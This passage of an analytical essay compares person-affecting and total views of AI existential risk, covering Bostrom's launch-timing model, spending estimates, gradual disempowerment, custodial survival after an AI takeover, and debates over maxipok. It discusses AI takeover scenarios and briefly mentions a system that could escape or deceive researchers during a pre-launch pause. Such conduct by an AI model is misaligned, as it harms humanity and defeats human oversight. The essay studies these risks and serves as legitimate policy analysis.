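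In practice people could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom supposes that this work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the initial risk is *p*<sub>0</sub> and people launch after *t* years, their life expectancy is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

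The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The rate *r* measures safety progress and is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year.

Bostrom's solution amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to:

*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

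Another month of safety work is worthwhile only if the risk is above a threshold, where the work saves more expected life than is lost to deaths during that month. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%.

| Annual fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if initial risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
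| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waits come from Bostrom's main table, except that this table corrects his 14.3 years to 31.4. A reader noticed the mistake, and the formula confirms it. With an initial risk of 50%, the longest wait in the table comes from moderate progress, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

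Bostrom has not published an impersonal version of the model and says he may never write one, but his 2003 figures give a rough idea of the result. Suppose each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, and safety work reduces an initial risk of 20% by 10% a year for as long as necessary. The best wait is then about 160 years on the total view, compared with eight months if only people alive now count.

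The difference shrinks if humanity might destroy itself in some other way during the wait. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would end it, the best wait on the total view falls to about 29 years.

The eight-month delay may also be too short. The model assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% risk of death each year, since that gives a life expectancy of 40 years. For eight billion people, this means about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites elsewhere in the paper. Most deaths are among the old, so fewer people die in the first years of a delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the rule would be to launch when the risk reached about 6%, which would take 11 years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter than that, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but still much longer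 than eight months.

People alive now also have conflicting interests. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the same rule, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects another sixty should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that the sick and the poor also have less to lose from an early launch. He thinks the best date is probably earlier if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do. It would be later on the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom rejects this view, at least for a world where medicine can restore old people to youthful health.

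Discounting the future usually lengthens the best wait before launch. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better, people who discount the future want it sooner. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and later life is ten times as good, the same discount rate shortens the best wait from about nine years to four.

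### Why Bostrom recommends a late pause

Safety work may progress faster once researchers can study the system they plan to launch. In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months after developers have a system capable of AGI. It then falls by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10% in the first 1.3 years. At today's death rate, about 1% of the world's population would die in that time.

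If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months for an initial risk of 20% and 1.3 years for an initial risk of 50%. If people could also choose when to reach AGI, the best plan in both cases would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Developers could also decide as they go, launching early if the system does well in safety tests and late if it does badly. In one of Bostrom's examples, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, although the risk at launch rises slightly.

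The advice assumes that researchers can safely study a system capable of AGI before they launch it. If the system could escape or deceive them, much of the danger would come during the pause before launch, so hurrying to reach that pause would be harder to justify.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Governments might pause too early and be unwilling to do so again when it mattered more. They might exempt military projects or push the work into secret programmes. Chips might keep improving, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

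### Takeovers that people survive

Bostrom uses "doom" to mean human extinction caused by AI. In a footnote, he generalizes this to the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. Custodial survival is not doom in either sense. He writes that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die.

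Whether that is right depends on how long the survivors live. If a takeover were certain and killed half of all people, the share Greenblatt estimates on average, launching would increase life expectancy only if the survivors lived more than 80 years.

Consider a launch with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Years of life | Contribution to life expectancy | "Doom" in Bostrom's model? | Existential catastrophe, if defined by lost potential? |
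|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Custodial survival | 20% | 40 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Success | 60% | 1,400 | 840 | No | No |

With this launch of superintelligence, life expectancy is 848 years, about 21 times what people could expect without it. Someone who defines catastrophe by lost potential, and expects the AI systems to do little of value, would also be correct to say that the launch has a 40% chance of existential catastrophe.

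However, putting the 20% chance of extinction into the simple formula and ignoring custody would overstate life expectancy. The result would be 1,120 years instead of 848, because this counts the captives as living for 1,400 years. Counting them as dead would be much closer, at 840 years.

The mistake also affects the timing. If safety work reduces both risks by 10% a year, the best wait is about seven years, but counting only the 20% chance of extinction gives a wait of eight months. Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore still needs to know how likely custodial survival is and how long the captives would live.

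### Objections and replies

The simple test has the same problem as any measure that adds everyone's prospects together. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would pass the test, because the average is 42 years. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than this, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

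Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching would increase life expectancy under the given assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

He also pointed out that in his later models, extra years are worth less to people who already have many. But this does not distinguish the two launches, because each person has a 3% chance of a long life in both. With Bostrom's main estimate of how quickly that value declines, and no discounting, the break-even risk only falls from 97% to 93%. The moral objections to killing and inequality are stronger, but they come from outside the model.

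Other commenters objected that the model leaves out people's wishes for their children and for the world to go on. Bostrom argues in the paper that concern for children and grandchildren, who have time to wait, may roughly cancel out concern for parents and grandparents, who do not. This is plausible for relatives who are alive now, but the argument fails for unborn descendants because there are no unborn ancestors to balance them. Bostrom said that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

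Even modest concern for future generations can greatly delay the best launch date. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%.

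Bostrom doubts that governments care much about people who might live thousands of years from now. He thinks their behaviour is closer to benefiting current citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out after everyone alive now has had a happy life. The model requires the second attitude, which does seem much rarer.

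Another objection is that medicine might extend people's lives without superintelligence. If people could expect another 100 years instead of 40, the best wait in the same example would increase from eight months to between eight and nine years. Bostrom includes cases like this, such as one in which a medical breakthrough gives people a life expectancy of 1,400 years just as AGI becomes possible, five years from now. With an initial risk of 50%, the breakthrough increases the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

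One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that progress has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late. He thinks that if people were safe from both ageing and global disasters, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

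Some critics worry more about how people will use the model than about the model itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom says the thought of Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view for later, which Haggstrom calls a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may take from the paper. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

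Haggstrom notes that under Bostrom's model, launching immediately is sometimes best even at a 95% risk of doom. In the paper's main table, this happens only if safety work makes no progress. Still, the paper is easy to quote without its assumptions. When the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in February 2026, the comparison with surgery came before the statement that the analysis takes a person-affecting stance.

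According to the paper, however, the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom wrote that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as one can advise a patient who will make the final decision about surgery. He also wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be "a component in a more plausible complex view", or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision.

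On that account, the dates in his tables are what one faction would ask for, rather than recommendations. The reader's calculation suggests that this faction could agree to wait another decade and lose only a tenth of its expected years.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

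About 170,000 people die every day, so more than seven million will die in six weeks. It would be wrong to blame those deaths on the delay, because other companies can go on training models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in a response to Amodei that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Between 340,000 and 510,000 people would die in that time.

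Even the smaller figures are the cost in lives only under several assumptions:

- **The treatments arrive later by the same amount.** The AI Futures Project estimated the delay to dangerous capabilities, and life-saving medicine might depend more on clinical trials and factories than on when those capabilities arrive.
- **The treatments would have saved everyone who died in those days.** Some of the 170,000 die in accidents or from violence, and others are so ill that they would need treatment within hours.
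- **The eventual launch succeeds.** If it has only a 60% chance of success, as in the example above, the expected cost falls to between about 200,000 and 310,000 lives.
- **The delay does not make AI any safer.** If it does, we have to subtract the lives it saves.

The last assumption may matter most. The upper figure of 510,000 is about 0.006% of the world's population, so if the delay reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.006 percentage points, it would prevent as many deaths in expectation as it caused. Six weeks of work on security and alignment might easily do that, though nobody could measure so small a change.

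Bostrom advises pausing late, so whether his advice supports Anthropic's six-week pause depends on how close AGI is. If the company's next model would be close to AGI, the pause came at about the time he recommends. If AGI is still years away, he would expect the same six weeks to be more useful later. On the total view, a three-day delay loses less than a hundred-billionth of the future's value, so almost any improvement in safety would justify it.

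## Which AI dangers would gain or lose priority?

On the total view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is enormously valuable. Bostrom illustrated this with his lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 10<sup>16</sup> on Earth. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (one in a hundred million) would then save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the same reduction would save 82.

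| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved, out of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | Expected lives saved, out of 8.2 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a percentage point | 100 million | 82 |
| A thousandth of a percentage point | 100 billion | 82,000 |
| A tenth of a percentage point | 10 trillion | 8.2 million |
| One percentage point | 100 trillion | 82 million |

Bostrom adds that one might think even the tiniest cut in existential risk worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, a cut of a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point is worth a billion lives, but if only people now alive count, the cut must be about 12 percentage points. The gap is wider under his larger estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> lives, most of them simulated on computers. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, as he supposes, cutting the risk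 by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives (Bostrom's own total, 10<sup>20</sup>, seems to be a slip). If only people now alive count, the same cut is worth less than a ten-billionth of one life.

If only living people count, it no longer follows that a tiny chance of saving humanity outweighs everything else. A tiny cut in extinction risk can still be worth making if it is cheap. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point for $1 million would save lives at about $12,000 each. If the same cut cost $1 billion, each life would cost about $12 million, and many other programmes would do more good with the money.

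Arguments based on a sizeable risk in the near future still hold without the impersonal theory of value. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 82 million people in expectation, about as many as die worldwide in sixteen months. Most published estimates of AI risk are well above 1%, so there may be room for cuts of that size. But these arguments only apply to dangers that would arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive.

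The larger count also depends on humanity lasting a very long time after it survives the present danger. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries. With ten billion people per century, that is 50 billion future lives, and cutting today's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save about 500 of them. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that the case for longtermism arguably depends heavily on the present being an unusually dangerous period.

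### What should governments pay?

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people will pay $700 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to disasters that kill at least five billion people. They consider a ten-year programme for the United States that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

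- The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a disaster is at least 5/9. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
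- If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

The programme is therefore worth its cost to living Americans even if nobody else counts. The margin is fairly thin on these cautious figures, since a cut of less than about 0.08 points would not justify the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits to all Americans are more than 20 times the cost.

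AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, and biosecurity for nearly all the rest. By the same arithmetic, the benefits to living Americans alone would cover the cost of the AI work if it cut the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

One step in Shulman and Thornley's argument does depend on the definition of catastrophe. To show that the danger is serious, they combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, and get at least a 17% chance of five billion deaths over the next century. But Ord's 10% is for the loss of humanity's potential, which people might survive. If half of that 10% comes from takeovers that kill few people, the total falls to about 12.5%. The lower total leaves less risk to reduce, but it doesn't change the value of reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage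 points.

In the online discussion, MacAskill gives a shorter version of the calculation. He values a statistical life at $10 million and concludes that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. His figure is cautious, since the cut would save 330,000 expected lives, worth $3.3 trillion. He does not expect governments to spend that much, but he thinks people will want more protection as the dangers become more obvious.

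Christopher Clay, another participant, doubts that the figure reflects public feeling, because governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, adds that officials designed the figure for much smaller choices. Tremlett's objection seems minor for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which changes each person's risk by about 5 in 10,000, not far from the changes economists study. It is more serious when the risk is several per cent, because few people could afford to pay proportionally more.

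### Jones's model of AI spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

In the model, a typical person has income *y* and spends *x* of it on safety. A single extinction risk, *δ*(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

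*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

The first term is the benefit of consuming the remaining income now. The second is the chance of survival times the value of the rest of the person's life, *V*, with a small discount *β* for the delay. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations and assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

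| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs but zero in a third, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

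These figures look too high for the value of life that Jones assumes. At $10 million per life, removing the avoidable half of a 1% risk is worth $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years. It therefore cannot make sense to pay 15.8% a year to remove only part of that half. The model in this March 2025 draft seems to count the cost of only one year's spending, although the spending continues for ten. If we count all ten years, the baseline calls for no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and a 5% risk justifies roughly 8% of GDP a year.

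The Australian minister Andrew Leigh has already used the original numbers in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He reports that Jones's "baseline selfish calibration" supports spending more than 8% of GDP.

Jones is also far less optimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much spending would reduce risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's US GDP. With Jones's baseline assumptions, spending that much would cut the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the cut they expect from their broader programme. If the programme achieved only that much, it would fail their test. They defend their own figure mainly by saying that it sets a low bar. Whether a large budget is worthwhile for living people therefore depends on how effective the spending would be, and nobody yet has the evidence to tell.

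### Gradual disempowerment

The danger discussed so far is that AI kills people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any sudden takeover or any AI system planning one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. A ruler who treats people too badly risks strikes, revolts or an army that refuses orders. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

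If AI does nearly all the work, firms and governments no longer need people. Competition then pushes each of them to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that insist on human oversight fall behind. People also can't count on one to correct the other. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

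Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. Almost all activity might eventually serve purposes that mean nothing to humans. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on.

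Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable outcome as "an enormous loss of human potential", since humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. The loss is irrecoverable if people have no money, votes or labour left to win back their influence. As with custodial survival, this outcome fits Ord's definition only if the machines do little of value with the resources, or if human control itself matters a great deal. They do not argue for either condition at length.

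Which of these harms would people now alive suffer? Several of them could come within decades:

- lost wages, if governments do not replace them
- food, housing or energy that people can no longer afford
- police states that can stop protests before they start
- AI-made propaganda and entertainment that exploit people's weaknesses

People might mind losing influence over the distant future, but the loss need not make their own lives any worse. Kulveit and colleagues say that a culture made mostly by AI but still meant for humans is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

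The speed of gradual disempowerment also affects its priority. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and he expects that the last humans would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. On that forecast, gradual disempowerment would kill most people now alive. If it takes two centuries, those who count only people alive now have little reason to make it a priority, unless they expect those people to live that long.

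### Six cases compared

The table ranks six events by how bad each would be if it happened. It assumes that AI systems in control do little of value, that captives get 40 good years, and that gradual disempowerment leaves people comfortable and able to buy whatever medicine exists. It also assumes that the dictatorship makes life 30% worse, which is an invented figure. The last two columns use the earlier baselines of 40 and 720 years, on the assumption that the 720-year baseline depends on advanced AI.

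| Event | By lost potential | By deaths among people now alive | By lost prospects, 40-year baseline | By lost prospects, 720-year baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal AI takeover | 1st: nothing of value remains | 1st: everyone dies | 1st: 100% | 1st: 100% |
| Custodial survival | Joint 2nd: humans keep Earth at most | Joint 4th: none | Joint 4th: no loss | Joint 2nd: 94% |
| Gradual disempowerment | Joint 2nd: the same loss, more slowly | Joint 4th: none | Joint 4th: no loss | 6th: no loss |
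| Permanent human dictatorship using AI | 5th: people may still settle space and live fairly well | 3rd: the regime kills some opponents | 3rd: 30% | 5th: 30% |
| AI-enabled pandemic that kills half of humanity | 6th: civilisation recovers | 2nd: about 4.1 billion | 2nd: 50% | 4th: 50% |
| Permanent ban on advanced AI | 4th: humanity never reaches technological maturity | Joint 4th: the ban itself kills nobody | Joint 4th: no loss | Joint 2nd: 94% |

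Lethal takeover ranks first in every column. The pandemic's rank changes the most, from last by lost potential to second by deaths, although it kills too few people to meet Shulman and Thornley's five-billion threshold. If people would otherwise live ordinary lifespans, a 2% chance of this pandemic is as bad for living people as a 1% chance of a lethal takeover. On the total view, the pandemic matters mainly because it could leave humanity more vulnerable to a later disaster.

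Nuclear war shows the same pattern. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a government that counts lives saved in the near term to pay more attention to nuclear risk than one that looks mainly to the far future.

The dictatorship's priority is the least certain, because it depends so much on the ruler. A regime that filled the galaxy with miserable people would be worse than extinction on the total view. Dictatorships have so far ended when rulers died or their soldiers changed sides, and AI might prevent both. MacAskill cites institutions enforced by AGI, perhaps under immortal rulers, as one reason to think that someone will permanently fix the direction of civilisation this century. He considers this quite a bit more likely than extinction,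 while Mogensen's instinct is that extinction is at least as likely.

Gradual disempowerment would quickly gain priority if people stopped living comfortably under it. If they could no longer get food or shelter after 20 years, they would lose half their prospects measured against a 40-year baseline and 97% against the longer one.

### A permanent ban

A ban on advanced AI would prevent the takeovers in the table, but under some definitions the ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's examples of permanent stagnation include a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent ban on advanced AI could have the same effect, unless humanity reached technological maturity another way.

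The best-known proposal is less absolute. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities behind it, and research into better algorithms. They explain in the book's *Why a research ban?* that a breakthrough might let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, which would make a ban much harder to enforce. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

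A delay of a century or two is easily acceptable on the total view, but for people now alive it is as good as permanent. Whether they should mind depends on what AI would have done for them. If they would live another 40 years either way, they lose little from a ban and avoid the risk of a lethal takeover. But if the launch described earlier would have given them 848 years on average, a ban that leaves them 40 takes away 95% of those years. The person-affecting view can therefore justify either supporting or opposing a ban.

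### Where priorities agree and where they part

Both valuations support work to prevent a lethal takeover. Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the far future, because the best measures, such as AI safety research, already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure achieves less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

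A policy devoted to the far future would keep spending long after this. Shulman and Thornley think it could lead governments to cut pensions and medical care, or to build underground colonies whose residents never leave. They think no democracy would accept such sacrifices. Jones's equation implies spending more than 95% of GDP on safety if future people together count for a million times as much as people now alive.

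Some work helps only the far future. A refuge that lets a few thousand people survive and rebuild could save most of humanity's potential, but it would save almost nobody now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund refuges as far as citizens want to pay for them out of moral conviction. If that were $5 per American per year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. MacAskill mentions work that would help people now alive even less, such as planning the best use of resources beyond the solar system, or trying to ensure that a misaligned AI creates a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. The AI project would be worth nothing if only people now alive count.

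Other work mainly benefits people who are already alive. For example, developers might try to give AI systems at least a slight preference for sparing humans, so that a takeover would be less likely to kill everyone. On the total view, this has very little value unless the AI systems also let humans keep a large part of the future.

The disagreement is sharpest if people must choose between living under AI control and resisting it. Suppose AI systems have taken over and offer everyone 40 comfortable years. Resistance has a 10% chance of restoring human control, and if it fails, the AI systems kill everyone. On the total view, people should resist, because a 10% chance of the whole future is worth far more than a comfortable life under AI control. On a view that counts only people alive now, they should surrender if they would live only 40 years in freedom, because resistance would give them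 four years on average. But if they would live an average of 720 years in freedom, resistance would give them 72 years on average, so they should resist on this view too.

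## Should one definition cover both extinction and survival without control?

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions put extinction and survival under AI control in the same category, as long as the AI systems do little of value with the future. Anyone who had to choose between living under AI control and risking death in a revolt would see the two outcomes as very different. Defenders of the definitions think this difference matters less than the loss of potential that both outcomes involve.

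### The case for one definition

People have recovered from wars, plagues and tyrannies because some of them survived with enough freedom to rebuild. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, and captives under permanent AI control would not have the freedom to do it. Defining catastrophe by lost potential directs attention to mistakes that nobody can correct later.

A single definition may also suit people who do not yet know which futures are best. According to *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a minimum and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what our potential is. Humanity could not carry out this plan if it went extinct or survived without control over its future, so people who are unsure what is valuable have a reason to avoid both outcomes.

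This reason is stronger for extinction than for custodial survival. Captives could still think and argue, and nobody could be certain that their captivity was permanent. If there is even a small chance that the AI systems will one day listen to them or give up control, some options remain open.

Defenders of the definition also point out that people with different moral theories can use it. One person may want to avoid existential catastrophe for the sake of future well-being, and another out of loyalty to humanity's shared projects, a reason Bostrom takes from Adams. They can work together without first agreeing on whose lives count.

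### Maxipok

Bostrom turned the definition into practical advice with *maxipok*, the rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. As MacAskill and Assadi note in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom had already written in *Astronomical Waste* that for total utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

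The rule is simple because it sorts outcomes into only two groups, but it therefore ignores all differences within each group. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover, and a takeover would be equally likely to kill everyone or to end in custodial survival. One safety programme would reduce the chance of a takeover to 9%, while another would leave it at 10% but ensure that nobody died if a takeover happened.

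If all takeovers are existential catastrophes, maxipok implies choosing the first programme, because the second does nothing to make an OK outcome more likely. On the total view this is the right choice, since any of these takeovers would waste nearly the whole future. But the second programme saves 410 million living people in expectation, compared with 41 million for the first. Someone who counts only people alive now, and expects them to live ordinary lifespans, should therefore choose the second.

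### Cremer and Kemp's objections

Cremer and Kemp argue that the usual definitions express a techno-utopian ideal that few people share. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians would be only a small part of that group. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life on Earth without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war is. They suspect that many people would not regard the two outcomes as morally equivalent.

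Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory can be true, but they worry that relying on one minority view is risky and undemocratic when we are uncertain about morality and the decisions affect everyone. Defenders of Bostrom's definition can point out that two events can belong to the same category without being equally bad. This is a fair defence of the definition, but not of maxipok, which gives equal weight to every existential catastrophe.

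Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord's definition is any more neutral than Bostrom's, even though it does not mention technological maturity. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecoverable collapse, and they see no reason why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them.

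They also find Ord's plan circular. Humanity is supposed to make itself safe from existential risk before the Long Reflection, but it cannot tell which risks are existential until it knows what its potential is, which the Long Reflection is meant to determine.

Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest the best reply to this. An asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures, so people can agree to prevent it without agreeing which of those futures is best. This reply works well for extinction but is weaker for comfortable captivity, because people disagree about whether the futures that captivity removes are much better than the one it leaves.

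Another reply is that one can reach similar priorities without any techno-utopian ideal. Someone might want only for eight billion ordinary people to live contentedly on Earth for another million years, and might give each later life 1% of the weight of a present one. Later generations would still have more than 100 times the total weight of everyone alive today, so this person should care about extinction mainly for the sake of those later generations. But this person would lose almost nothing if AI systems kept the Earth as a comfortable reserve for those million years. The reply therefore supports giving high priority to preventing extinction, but not putting custodial survival in the same category.

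Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects:

- extinction ethics, on how good or bad human extinction would be
- existential ethics, on how good or bad different forms of society are
- catastrophic risks, on what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are
- extinction risks, on what could cause human extinction and how likely it is

They think scientists can study the last two without settling the ethical questions. That seems right, but custodial survival has no obvious place in this scheme. Whether it would be bad is a question for existential ethics, while its likelihood depends on the future abilities and goals of AI systems. Researchers would need to study that likelihood alongside the risk of extinction, since the same takeover could lead to either. Adding a fifth subject, the risk of permanently losing control, would give custodial survival a place.

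### Would extinction by AI be bad?

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process in which humanity dies out, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. People disagree about whether being extinct would add anything to this:

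- On *equivalence views*, it adds nothing, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.
- On *further-loss views*, it is bad in itself because of what disappears with humanity, such as future happiness, science, art or the memory of the dead.
- On *pro-extinctionist views*, it is better than continuing to exist, for example because it ends human suffering or the damage humans do to nature. Most people who hold these views still oppose killing anyone.

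One of Torres's examples shows how equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views differ. A superintelligence uses honest arguments to convince everyone that having children is wrong, and the human species dies out over the next 120 years. On an equivalence view, this need not be bad. On a further-loss view it is a tragedy, and on most pro-extinctionist views it is very good.

The table compares this with a violent extinction and applies the same reasoning to custodial survival. It groups further-loss views by what the loss is on each view.

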